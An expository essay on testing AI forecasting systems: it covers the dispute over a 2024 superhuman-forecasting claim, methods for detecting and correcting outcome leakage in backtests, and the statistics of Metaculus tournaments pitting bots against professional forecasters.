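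Most critics focused on leakage. The announcement had used "Will Israel attack Iran before May 1, 2024?" as an example question. In the comments on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a discussion-forum version of the announcement, one reader searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with a cutoff of October 1, 2023. The first result was an article dated August 2022 that included updates from April 19, 2024. The bot's code looked for dates in each page's hidden tags, but the date in this article's tags was also 2022.

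The assumed training cutoff was doubtful too. Halawi pointed out that GPT-4o could name Mike Johnson as the new speaker of the US House of Representatives, a post he won in late October 2023. The Metaculus data included a question about it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024), the model also seemed to have information about an earthquake in November.

Halawi then ran the bot's code on 324 questions that all opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195, worse than the crowd's 0.141. By MacKay's rule of thumb, that gap is more than two standard errors unless the two sets of forecasts typically differed by almost 50 percentage points. So the bot's loss was probably not bad luck, though we can't tell from this result which kind of leak had helped it before. Some readers wanted an independent check of Halawi's work before relying on it.

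FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* added that the bot had beaten the crowd only after its probabilities were mathematically adjusted, while the crowd's were not. FutureSearch sells AI forecasts and declared this conflict of interest. Another commenter found an inconsistency that could be detected without scoring the forecasts, since the bot gave Iran a 35% chance of having a nuclear weapon before 2030 but only a 30% chance before 2040.

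One of the Center's researchers replied that the team had screened out leaked articles more carefully than the critics assumed, and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, defended the claim. The announcement had explained that "superhuman" meant roughly as accurate as a crowd, not better in every respect. A Metaculus employee invited the Center to settle the matter by entering the bot in a live tournament and offered to pay for its use of the model.

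The claim now looks premature. Metaculus reported that its professional forecasters had beaten the bots by a large margin in all four quarterly tournaments it had compared by May 2026.

### Do the defences work?

The safest way to keep outcomes out of the training data is to use only questions about events after the model's release. The stated cutoff is unreliable, but developers rarely change a released version of a model, so its release date is a reliable limit. Paleka and colleagues suggest a looser rule, a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff. The 2024 dispute supports using a buffer, since even two months would have excluded both Johnson's election and the earthquake.

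Testing a model only on events after its training cutoff or release limits the number of available questions. Suppose a model's training data end in January, its developer releases it in April, and a tester examines it in July. The tester has six months of events to use if they count from the cutoff, or three if they count from the release. Neither window is long enough to test a forecast made a year ahead. The window is also shrinking, because developers now release models sooner after the cutoff and replace them faster.

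Testers can block leaks from search completely by saving copies of web pages before the outcomes exist. Bosse and colleagues did this in October 2025 by having an agent research each question on the live web and saving what it found. They could then give the same evidence to models that came out later. For example, Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released near the end of the year, forecast from research that GPT-5 had done. This method tests only the later model's judgement, because the model can't do its own research. It also doesn't help if the model's training data include the outcomes.

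*Hindcast* offers a broader archive, a frozen copy of public Reddit posts. Ye and colleagues choose a past date for each Polymarket question, let the model read only posts from before that date, and compare its forecast with the outcome and with the market price at the time. However, Reddit alone is a narrow source of news. Users can also edit old posts, so the archive is safest if someone copied it before the events in question.

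A modern search engine can introduce hindsight through its ranking, even when the pages come from an archive. An earlier FutureSearch benchmark kept only stored pages but ranked them with Google's live search, and its developers acknowledged that this might introduce bias. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages by simple word counts or with an older model, which would avoid hindsight but might find much worse evidence. El Lahib and colleagues recommend archives but leave it to others to measure how much leakage archives prevent.

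A much easier approach is to instruct the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this on nine models with 470 yes-or-no Metaculus questions from 2023 to 2025 and found that it didn't work. If it had, a model would have done no better on questions that resolved before its training cutoff than on those that resolved afterwards. The two groups contain different questions, so a difference in difficulty could explain part of any gap for a single model. Testing several models helps with this, because the same question can fall before one model's cutoff and after another's.

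This failure is unsurprising given the GPT-4o example, where changing the date in the instructions changed what the model reported about Biden and Xi without changing its training. Instructions can't remove an outcome's influence on the probability a model gives, even if they stop the model from mentioning that outcome.

The most thorough defence would be to use a model trained only on text that is years old. A reader of FutureSearch's critique proposed training a large model only on text from before 2014 and having it forecast the following decade. The model could not recall any of the outcomes, and it could be tested on ten years of questions, including long-range ones. FutureSearch replied that it would try something similar if it had the computing power, but neither reported testing the idea.

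The same discussion included the idea of training the model further on its scored forecasts. FutureSearch warned that this would teach it partly how to forecast and partly what happened, so its later answers would no longer be a fair test of forecasting. Paleka and colleagues add that training on the events in date order only teaches it to predict a short way ahead. Even without such training, the record would belong to the special model, and a buyer would have to guess how well it applied to the product on sale, which has a different training set and probably a different design.

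### What live tests remove

A live test prevents all of these leaks, including those from choosing questions by their outcomes. The system can search the whole web without a date filter, as it would for a customer.

An AI forecasting system can also find other people's forecasts. Metaculus and the prediction markets publish theirs, and a bot that copied a good crowd would score very well without any skill of its own. Some of these forecasts can legitimately be in the training data. Traders on the play-money market Manifold began betting in May 2023 on whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and they explained their reasons.

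For its first bot tournament, Metaculus therefore collected the bots' forecasts before it revealed the crowd's, and its professionals answered in a private project. It also favoured questions that weren't available elsewhere. This works for a tournament whose organisers write the questions, but nobody can hide the price of a contract that is already trading. Backtests with good controls on the training cutoff have the same weakness. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes one by the Financial Times on US interest-rate decisions, in which the AI's explanations showed heavy reliance on market-based forecasts. (Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the matter.)

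Paleka and colleagues propose giving every system the crowd's forecast and scoring only how much the system improves on it, so that copying would earn no credit. A user who just wants a good probability for an election may not care whether the system copied it, since the copy is as accurate as the original. The foundation with the question about colds should care, because its question has no market forecast for a bot to copy.

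## Measuring leakage and correcting the score

A tester who can't keep outcomes from leaking into a backtest may still be able to measure how much they helped the model's score. Testers usually compare a model's scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on questions that resolved afterwards. Memorised answers can only help with the earlier questions, so testers tend to treat a better score on those as a sign of leakage.

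In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) applied this check to 15 language models, using 208 questions from Manifold. Eleven had questions on both sides of their cutoffs, and all eleven were more accurate on the earlier ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points. Douven attributed these gaps to contamination.

But a model can fail the check without having seen any of the answers, as Zhang and Stadie showed in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026). For each of five leading models, they kept only the ForecastBench market questions that resolved at least 30 days after the model's stated cutoff. They split these questions at the median date and compared the model's Brier score with the crowd's in each half. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all did significantly better relative to the crowd in the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. Only MiniMax-M3 passed, with a gap of 0.017.

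The likely reason is that a model's information becomes outdated. If its training data end in January, they contain much more information about a February vote than about a November one. Zhang and Stadie call this legitimate advantage recency. It can produce a larger gap when a test covers a longer period. When they gave all five models the same questions, which resolved between March and July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017.

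That second result is less precise than it looks, because all five confidence intervals still include a gap of 0.04. It also can't confirm that the stated cutoffs are right, although Zhang and Stadie use it that way. If GPT-5's training data ran into early 2025, past its stated cutoff of September 2024, the gap would still have vanished on questions from 2026. But wrong cutoff dates would have to explain the gaps of four models from three companies, so recency is the more plausible cause.

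The effect of recency on accuracy varies, so a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) found that accuracy on questions about daily news fell gradually in the months before the cutoff and faster afterwards. *FOReCAst* (2025), which tested older models, found no clear advantage on questions close to the cutoff.

A model that has seen the answers can also pass the check. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked models whether 675 cancer trials would run to completion. The score was the chance that a completed trial got a higher forecast than one that stopped early, so guessing would score 0.5. Nearly all the outcomes predated Claude Opus 5.5's training cutoff, and it could give the exact registry number of 69% of the trials from their designs alone. Yet it scored 0.915 on trials with results posted by 2022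 and 0.886 on those posted since 2025, which looks like steady skill.

Whether accuracy falls after a model's training cutoff also depends on how the questions are written. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write multi-step problems from maths and physics papers. Eight models scored on average 2.2 percentage points higher on problems from papers published after their cutoffs. On fill-in-the-blank questions from the same collection of papers, accuracy mostly fell after the cutoff.

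### Why more questions don't help

A backtest score combines skill, recency and leakage. Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.18 on later ones. Without leaked answers, its score on the earlier questions would be 0.12 if the whole difference is due to fresher knowledge, or 0.18 if it is all due to leakage. Another 10,000 questions would make both averages more precise, but they wouldn't show how much of the difference is due to leakage, because either explanation could account for a better score on any earlier question.

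Zhang and Stadie prove this in general, assuming only that leakage doesn't worsen forecasts on average and that it stops at the cutoff. The true inflation can then be anywhere from zero to 1 minus the measured Brier score, an upper limit of 0.88 in this example. Inflation of 0.88 is implausible because the model without leakage would have to be certain and wrong every time, but ruling it out requires information from outside the backtest.

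### What a half-remembered answer is worth

Call the honest forecast h and the outcome Y (1 or 0). Zhang and Stadie assume that leakage moves the forecast some fraction w of the way from h to Y, so the model says

(1 − w)h + wY.

The remaining error is (1 − w)(h − Y). If b is the honest Brier score, (h − Y)², the new score is (1 − w)²b, and the improvement due to leakage is

b − (1 − w)²b = b·w(2 − w).

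Suppose an honest model would have given 30% to an event that then happened, so b is 0.49.

| Share of the answer absorbed (w) | Forecast | Brier score | Gain from leakage | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.490 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 0.397 | 0.093 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 0.240 | 0.250 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.123 | 0.368 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.490 | 100% |

Half the leaked signal yields 75% of the full gain because the Brier score squares the error, so the first movements towards the truth improve the score most. A forecast of 65% doesn't look like a memorised answer, even though leakage has already produced most of the undeserved gain in the score.

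The gain also depends heavily on how surprising the outcome was. If the honest forecast had been 90%, b would be 0.01 and perfect recall could gain only 0.01. In a test of 100 questions, ten fully remembered surprises like the one in the table would improve the average score by 0.049, while ten fully remembered outcomes that the model expected at 90% would improve it by only 0.001. The share of questions that leaked is 10% in both cases, so it is a poor guide to the harm on its own.

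The other factor, w, tends to be larger for events that were widely covered. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) gives the example of Kodak, whose shares rose about 318% in a day in July 2020 after it announced a government loan to make drug ingredients. Llama 3.3, given only the company's name, ticker and the date, put the probability that the shares had risen at about 99.99%.

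The formula leaves out memories that mislead. In Fezzi's study, 30% of the trials that Claude recalled as stopped had been completed, as had 53% of those that DeepSeek recalled as stopped. The two estimators below don't need the formula, and they measure the net effect of helpful and misleading memories.

### The jump at the cutoff

Without leakage, a model's accuracy should change gradually over time. Its memory of outcomes ends at the training cutoff, so a tester can sort the questions by resolution date, estimate the average score just before and just after the cutoff, and attribute any sudden change to leakage. If the Brier score drifts slowly on both sides but jumps from 0.15 to 0.19 at the cutoff, leakage lowered the score by 0.04 just before the cutoff. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity.

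The calculation requires that nothing else, including the mix of questions, changes abruptly on the date training ended. One check is to repeat the calculation at dates when no training ended, where the jump should be close to zero.

The method also needs the correct cutoff date. Paleka and colleagues found that a model's knowledge can extend past its stated cutoff, and some models have no single cutoff. Google gives March 2026 for Gemini 3.6 Flash but notes that its knowledge of some subjects may stop in January 2025. Even with a correct date, the jump can be too small because little text about the last weeks before the cutoff reaches the training data. Some outcomes just after the cutoff, such as an election with decisive polls, are also nearly settled beforehand.

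A jump in accuracy at the cutoff measures leakage only near that date. To correct the score for a whole backtest, the tester has to guess how accuracy would have changed over the earlier period without leakage. When Zhang and Stadie tried this with coding problems, the correction for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −0.175 to 0.102, depending on the curve they fitted.

The method also works only for models without search. Leaks through search results continue after the cutoff, so they can inflate scores on both sides of it without changing the jump between them. This is a serious limitation because most commercial forecasting systems use search.

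### A clean control model

The second estimator is difference-in-differences, which compares the suspect model with a control model that can't have seen any of the answers. Suppose the suspect's Brier score worsens from 0.12 before its cutoff to 0.18 after it, while the control's worsens from 0.17 to 0.21 on the same questions. The control's change of 0.04 estimates the effect of recency and question difficulty. The suspect's change is 0.02 larger, so the estimated leakage is 0.02 and the corrected score on the earlier questions is 0.14.

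The control can be less accurate than the suspect overall, but without leakage, both models' accuracy must change by the same amount between the two periods. An old, weak model may have so little information about either period that its accuracy barely changes, and the calculation then counts the suspect's more recent knowledge as leakage. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the leakage estimate was 0.020 with GPT-5 as the control and 0.055 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026), which compares GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 after the older model's cutoff, runs the same risk.

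The control model therefore has to be old enough that its training data doesn't contain the answers, but still recent enough to resemble the model being tested. Testers can check the first requirement with the kind of question that exposed the Kodak example. Gao and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 whether a company's shares rose on a given date and allowed the answer "unknown". For dates after the model's training cutoff, the probability it assigned to "up" or "down" fell almost to zero.

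A control that can't memorise anything may still be unsuitable, because its input data can reveal the outcome. Fezzi trained a simple statistical model on older cancer trials, and its score fell from 0.789 on the trials with the oldest results to 0.550 on the newest. The registry replaces a trial's planned number of patients with the actual number. In the older group, a low number revealed which trials had stopped, but in the newest group it didn't, so the score could have fallen even if the newer trials were no harder to forecast.

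### Rewording the question

The third method can detect leakage but not measure it. The tester asks each question in several wordings and averages the forecasts to remove the effect of any one wording. The tester then calculates the covariance between the forecast and the remaining error (the outcome minus the forecast).

Suppose events have even odds and leakage moves a model's forecasts halfway from 50% to the actual outcome. The model forecasts 75% for events that happened and 25% for those that didn't. Its high forecasts are too low and its low forecasts are too high, so the covariance between forecast and error (outcome minus forecast) is 0.0625. A calibrated forecaster with no leakage has a covariance of zero, but so does a model that has memorised every answer, because it makes no errors.

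Underconfidence produces the same pattern as partial leakage, and overconfidence hides that pattern. The tester therefore has to correct the model's calibration first, using questions that can't have leaked. When Zhang and Stadie tried the probe on Qwen3.5, the result was significant with one standard calibration method but not with another. They use the probe only as a warning sign.

### Planting the answers

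To test the estimators, Zhang and Stadie needed models with a known amount of leakage. They first re-analysed Hubble, a set of models that other researchers had trained from scratch with test questions inserted a known number of times. One copy of a question raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40.

They then trained two copies of Qwen3.5 further on the same 95 million tokens (words and parts of words), mixed with news-style articles about 988 forecasting questions. The articles stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 articles. For the copy trained on the outcomes, a single article improved the Brier score by about 0.01, as much as removing a ten-percentage-point error. Sixteen articles improved it by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. Questions with no articles showed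 no gain.

The gain was concentrated in the hardest questions, as the formula predicts. With 64 articles, it was 0.010 on the easiest fifth and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula's predictions were within the margin of error in seven of ten groups, but they were too high for the hardest questions because the twin absorbed less of the most surprising answers.

At the artificial cutoff, the informed twin's score jumped by 0.052, compared with 0.012 for the clean twin. The first estimator therefore located the leak correctly. But the true average gain on the planted questions was only 0.024, so adding 0.052 to the backtest score would have overcorrected it. One reason for the gap is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which biased the informed twin towards "no" on every question. That did little harm before the cutoff, where fewer than one event in five happened, but it worsened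 the score by 0.028 on the later questions, where more than a third did.

The usual before-and-after comparison was also correct, giving 0.053 for the informed twin and 0.001 for the clean one, so the experiment doesn't show that the estimators beat it. Recency had caused a false alarm with the five leading models, but it didn't here.

### Results for current models

Zhang and Stadie tested four models for a jump at each model's cutoff, using MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as controls. Both controls are newer and may have memorised some answers, but their cutoffs are in January 2026 and shouldn't cause a jump at the dates tested. In a separate analysis, they compared five models with GPT-5 before and after July 2025. The last column shows the smallest leakage that each test had an 80% chance of detecting.

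| Model | Control | Estimated leakage | 95% interval | Detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Two newer models | −0.009 | −0.055 to 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Two newer models | 0.022 | −0.092 to 0.066 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | Two newer models | −0.051 | −0.130 to 0.007 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | Two newer models | 0.034 | −0.007 to 0.070 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.5 | GPT-5 | 0.020 | −0.063 to 0.074 | 0.098 |
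| Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5 | −0.016 | −0.058 to 0.010 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5 | −0.034 | −0.088 to 0.000 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | GPT-5 | −0.031 | −0.076 to −0.002 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | GPT-5 | 0.000 | −0.039 to 0.026 | 0.046 |

None of the nine estimates is significantly positive, but this is only weak evidence against leakage. Even the most sensitive test would usually miss leakage of 0.03, which is three times the penalty for a ten-point error. Qwen3.5's cutoff is known only as "2026", so its training data may include answers from both before and after July 2025, and the test can't detect leakage that is equal in both periods.

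The estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 are significantly negative, which suggests that GPT-5 is an imperfect control. GPT-5 also failed a direct check, because Qwen3.5's score relative to GPT-5's fell by 0.015 a month on questions that neither model could have seen. Over the nine and a half months between the average dates of the two groups, that trend would amount to 0.14, seven times the estimated leakage.

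The same approach did find leakage in older models on LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solve rates 9 to 10 percentage points higher on problems from just before their own cutoffs than expected from the controls' results.

The one positive result for leakage in forecasting comes from GPT-5.5. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that two related models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1, made live, so those forecasts can't contain leaked answers. Zhang and Stadie had GPT-5.5 answer the same questions afterwards. Relative to the live forecasts, GPT-5.5 scored 0.078 better in the 90 days before its December 2025 cutoff than in the 90 days after (interval 0.057 to 0.124).

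Only 60 of the questions fell before the cutoff, and jumps at dates with no cutoff reached 0.048. Still, the jump at the actual cutoff stayed between 0.061 and 0.087 for every window length tried. This is good evidence of some leakage in GPT-5.5, but the amount is uncertain, particularly since the jump overstated the true gain in the twin experiment.

Fezzi's results show that a drop in score after the cutoff can be misleading evidence of leakage. GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.844 to 0.647 on 136 trials that became final after its cutoff. Claude Opus 5.5's fell almost as much on the same trials, from 0.899 to 0.722, although two thirds of them had become final before its own, later cutoff. Claude led GPT-5.5 by only 0.010 on the trials that Claude alone could have seen, and by 0.237 on those that neither could have seen. Memorisation would have made the lead larger on the first group. The 0.237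 lead rests on 43 trials, only nine of which stopped early, so its size is very uncertain.

### What a corrected backtest adds to a live record

Correcting a backtest adds the uncertainty of the leakage estimate to the score. In the comparisons with GPT-5, that estimate had a standard error of 0.016 to 0.035, even though each comparison used about 1,470 questions. For two forecasters who typically differ by ten percentage points on events with a 50% chance of happening, a live test reaches a standard error of 0.035 with about eight questions and 0.016 with about 40. A corrected backtest of well over a thousand questions can therefore provide no more evidence of overall accuracy than a few dozen live questions.

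More questions would help here, unlike with raw scores, though they can't fix a badly matched control. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of questions before the cutoff, 265 in the comparisons with GPT-5.

An uncorrected backtest is still an easy way to reject bad systems, because a system that does poorly despite possible help from leaked answers is unlikely to do well without them. For a system that does well, Zhang and Stadie advise publishing a corrected score only if the tester has a suitable control or a sound way to extend the jump to earlier questions. Otherwise, they advise reporting only the jump. They prefer live tests wherever people can wait for the outcomes.

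Live records also make later backtests easier to check. Zhang and Stadie could find the jump in GPT-5.5 only because ForecastBench had saved forecasts that older models made before the outcomes occurred. A developer who enters today's version in a live test will have clean forecasts to compare with the next version's backtest.

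## Live tests against professional forecasters

Since mid-2024, Metaculus has compared bots with its Pro Forecasters six times, always on questions whose outcomes nobody yet knew. The Pros led by 9 to 20 points in the first four comparisons. In the last two, in spring and summer 2026, the teams' scores were almost equal. Metaculus now calls the series FutureEval.

### How a season works

In spring 2026, Metaculus gave the bots a new question every two hours and closed each after 90 minutes. It annulled 30 of the 327 questions, leaving 297. A little over half were yes-or-no questions. The rest required a number, such as the average US petrol price in April, or a choice among several options.

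Each week Metaculus chose some of the upcoming questions roughly at random and also gave them to ten Pro Forecasters. The Pros had three days for each question, while the bots saw it only in the last 90 minutes. Neither side could see the other's forecasts. Metaculus scored the forecast that stood when the question closed, so a Pro who finished on the first day had to return to account for later news.

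The Pros could read one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments. They also had AI tools for research, but those Metaculus asked in 2025 said learning to work as a team had helped them more. The human benchmark is therefore a team of experienced forecasters with AI help.

To keep luck from inflating the bot team's score, Metaculus ranked the bots on the 198 questions that the Pros didn't see, giving some less weight because they were related, and took the ten bots with the highest totals. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus then averaged the head-to-head scores on the 99 shared questions and used a t-test to check whether the average differed from zero by more than luck would explain.

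The questions used to pick the bot team aren't fully separate from the questions used to score it, because both sets come from the same weeks of news. A bot that guessed right about one big story could be picked for the team because of that guess and then score well on other questions for the same reason. That would make the team look slightly better than it is, though taking the median of ten bots limits the effect of any one bot's luck.

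### Six results

The table gives the bot team's average score in each comparison. The last column shows 2.8 standard errors, the smallest true gap the test had an 80% chance of detecting.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 15 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 14 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 15 |
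| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 12 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 5 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 9 |

The summer interval follows from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports. For a gap of 0.26 to be that unremarkable, its standard error must be about 3.2 points. Wilson's p-value for the change since spring, 0.784, implies nearly the same figure. (Metaculus' p-value for spring, 0.247, comes from a one-sided test. The two-sided equivalent is about 0.49.)

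If Pros correctly said 50% for each of a series of coin tosses, bots that said 30% or 70% at random would score about −9 against them. A score of −20 corresponds to saying 21% or 79%, and −1.25 to saying 42% or 58%.

### An early false signal

Metaculus headlined its report on the fourth quarter of 2024 "Bots Are Closing the Gap". The Pros' lead over the bots had shrunk from 11.3 to 8.9 and was no longer statistically significant. One reader commented that they at first took this to mean the bots were nearly as good as the Pros, and realised only on a slower reading that it didn't. A test of that size would find a true gap of 8.9 significant only about two times in five. The gap was 17.7 in the next tournament and 20 in the one after that.

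The "team" that quarter was a single bot, pgodzinai, because the rules then allowed a team of one if the top bot was far enough ahead. Two of its forecasts show how much luck can affect a score over 100 questions. One question was whether Miami's lowest temperature in December would stay at or above Anchorage's highest. The bot forecast 12% and the Pros 86%. The answer was yes, so the bot lost 197 points, which lowered its average by about two points. Another question was whether Nvidia would end the year as the world's most valuable company. The bot put Nvidia's value at $1.2 trillion instead of the correct $3.6 trillion, and therefore forecast 3%, against the Pros' 72%. Nvidia didn't finish first, so the bot gained 124 points from its mistake.

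Metaculus pointed out that if the bot's probabilities had been right, its five worst questions would all have resolved against it less than once in a thousand times. But picking out the worst five of a hundred forecasts can make a good forecaster look incompetent. The same calculation for the bot's five best questions, using the Pros' probabilities, gives about one in 2,000.

Both sides were well calibrated, but the Pros were better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Their average forecast was 44 percentage points higher on questions that resolved yes than on those that resolved no, compared with a difference of 26 points for the bot.

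### Did the bots really improve?

Metaculus wrote after the fourth comparison that the true score might have been −15 all along. The four scores are consistent with this, because if the true gap never changed, scores with those standard errors would differ at least as much as these did about 30% of the time. But the spring 2026 score is more than four standard errors from −15, so the gap has narrowed, unless the questions changed in a way that favored the bots.

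The reasons are harder to determine because the score is relative and the Pros may have changed too. Metaculus kept a simple GPT-4o bot in the tournament throughout the first year, with only small changes. It finished 4th of 55 bots in the first season, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. So the bots as a group were improving that year, even though they didn't narrow the gap with the Pros. One explanation Metaculus gives is that the Pros were improving with practice.

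The other is that the questions became harder for bots. The first two tournaments had only yes-or-no questions. Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in early 2025, and in the second quarter the bot team scored −32.9 on multiple-choice questions and −23.2 on numeric ones, compared with −14.8 on yes-or-no questions. A fair comparison with 2024 would use only the yes-or-no score, which is still no improvement.

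In spring 2026 the bots scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on numerical questions. These groups are small, and only nine questions were multiple choice. The positive score may also partly reflect how forecasts are submitted. Bots submit theirs through a program, so their makers can put all the probability on whole numbers when fractions are impossible, while people have to draw a curve on a screen. Metaculus corrects questions where it notices this. Its software also rejects the very worst numerical forecasts, which spares bots some large losses, but the screen prevents people from submitting such forecasts too.

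### How many questions the gap needs

The published intervals show how much scores vary from one question to the next. In the second quarter of 2025, the interval was ±8.6 points on 93 questions, which implies a standard deviation of about 42 points for a single question's score. In spring 2026, the interval was ±3.6 points on 99 questions, which implies a standard deviation of about 18 points.

With a spread of 42, the formula N = (2.8 × s/Δ)² gives about 35 questions to detect a gap of 20 points. Metaculus had 93, so it was almost certain to detect a gap that large. The spring gap was 1.25 points, which would take about 1,650 questions to confirm with a spread of 18. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, the main tournament repeats every four months. At roughly 100 Pro questions a season, or 300 a year, collecting that many would take about five and a half years.

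The summer gap of 0.26 is too small to matter in practice or to detect with any feasible test. If the Pros again answered about 100 questions, the spread was about 32 points a question, and detecting the gap would take more than 100,000 questions, or nearly four centuries.

The fall in the spread from 42 to 18 shows that the bots and the Pros were giving much more similar probabilities by spring 2026. On even-odds questions, a spread of 42 corresponds to a difference of about 20 percentage points between the two teams' forecasts, and 18 corresponds to about 9. Two forecasters who nearly agree can't easily be far apart in accuracy. If the Pros had correctly given 50% on a series of questions and the bots had been nine percentage points off, the expected gap between their scores would have been only 1.6 points. The gap could be much larger only if both teams were wrong in the same direction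 and the bots were further off.

In the spring season, the Pros had the better score on 64% of the questions, or about 63 of the 99. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, a split at least that lopsided would occur in only about one in a hundred tournaments. But the bots tended to win by larger margins, so the average scores were close. Counting wins ignores those margins and rewards exaggerated forecasts, so Metaculus was right to keep to the log score it had chosen in advance.

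### Would the results count as equality?

Metaculus warned against reading its spring result as a tie. It hadn't set an equivalence margin in advance, so the result can't formally establish near-equality either.

With a margin of five points, the bots would have passed in spring, because the 90% interval runs from −4.3 to 1.8, wholly inside the margin. They would have narrowly failed in summer, when the interval runs from about −5.6 to 5.0. The observed gap was smaller than in spring, but the scores varied more, which widened the interval. Averaging the two seasons equally gives a gap of about 0.8 points and an interval from −3.8 to 2.3, which passes.

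But five points is a loose margin, equivalent to being about 15 percentage points off on every coin toss. A head-to-head margin of two points would be roughly as strict as the Brier margin of 0.01 used in the earlier examples, since both equal the penalty for being 10 percentage points off. Neither season passes at two points, nor does their average. If the teams really are equal, an 80% chance of passing would take about 700 questions with the spring spread, or a little over two years of tournaments, and about 2,200 questions with the summer spread, or more than seven years.

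The two 2026 seasons support the claim that the ten-bot team is probably within about four points of the Pros. A foundation choosing between an $8 answer and a panel costing thousands might accept a gap of that size. It would be unwise to call this parity without stating how large a difference still counts as parity.

### Person against bot

Metaculus also ranks each bot and Pro individually on the shared questions. In the second quarter of 2025, all ten Pros finished above every bot. In spring 2026, nine Pros finished above every bot, with GreeneiBot2 10th, Preseen-Atlas 11th and the last Pro 12th. Wilson reports that in summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten.

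The spring averages were close despite the gaps in rank. The Pros' averages ranged from 18.6 to 25.3 points a question, and GreeneiBot2 averaged 20.5, with an interval from 14.4 to 26.5. Preseen-Chestnut's average, over fewer questions, was higher and would have placed it fifth.

The winner's curse should favour the bots, because the top bot was the best of 173, while the ranking includes all ten Pros. The top bot still came only tenth in spring, which is decent evidence that a typical Pro was better than any single bot. The summer ranking is harder to interpret because 274 bots entered, and some of the four in the top ten may have been lucky.

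The Pros won clearly as individuals but barely as a team, most likely because they had already pooled their knowledge by reading one another's forecasts. Taking the median of ten forecasts that have already converged adds little accuracy. The bots worked separately, so taking their median cancelled more of their errors. If this explanation is right, the individual ranking overstates how well a Pro would do working alone for a client, without nine colleagues' forecasts to read.

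### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots compete against each other in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with $5,000 in prizes and new questions each week. A season has about fifty questions, such as who will win Nepal's elections.

In the spring 2026 Cup, people finished first and second, and Preseen's bot came third. The contest was too noisy to establish that humans and AIs were tied, although Alexander concluded that, given the role of luck, they were in a "statistical dead heat".

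An AI won the summer Cup, the first time one had won a season, The Economist reported in September in an article republished by Hindustan Times as *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) lists the standings on August 20, before the season ended. A bot called laertes led with 661 points, followed by two people with 621 and 588, then the bots cassi and manticAI with 557 and 533. Bots held five of the top ten places.

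Those leads are small for a contest of that length. If the gap between two leading entrants' scores varied from question to question only as much as the gap between the two teams did in spring, with a spread of 18 points, luck would typically shift the gap between their totals by almost 130 points over fifty questions. The first-place bot was 40 points ahead of the runner-up and 128 ahead of fifth place, and one surprising outcome could have reordered all five.

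Five bots in the top ten is stronger evidence of skill than one bot in first place. The five may have shared the same luck, but a simpler explanation is that several bots are now about as good as the Cup's leading human entrants. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, doubted a year earlier that language models could compete. De Neufville now thinks they are close to the best humans, but still calls the recent tournaments more like exhibitions than stringent head-to-head contests.

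A high rank in the Cup can also be less impressive than it sounds, because most entrants are casual forecasters who answer only a handful of questions and have little chance of a high total. In spring, one of Metaculus' own simple bots, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd among 1,130 people, in the top 3%. When Metaculus ranked it against only the 54 forecasters who answered more than three quarters of the questions, it was still 33rd, which means that most of these regular forecasters beat it and no one else did.

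### From a team to a product

The summer score of −0.26 is for the combined forecast of ten bots, which a customer cannot buy. Seven of the top ten bot makers in spring were hobbyists. Metaculus also picks the team from the same season's results, so nobody could have named its members in January. Only three of the spring members, pgodzinai, manticAI and CumulativeBot, had also been in the team for the second quarter of 2025.

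A single bot does worse than a team of bots. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. On coin tosses, −4.51 corresponds to an error of about 15 percentage points, compared with about 8 for the full team's −1.25. The difference between one bot and ten could be partly luck. If the bot's scores varied around the Pros' only as much as the team's did, confirming a gap of 4.51 would take about 130 questions, more than a season provides. A single bot's scores probably vary more, which would raise that number.

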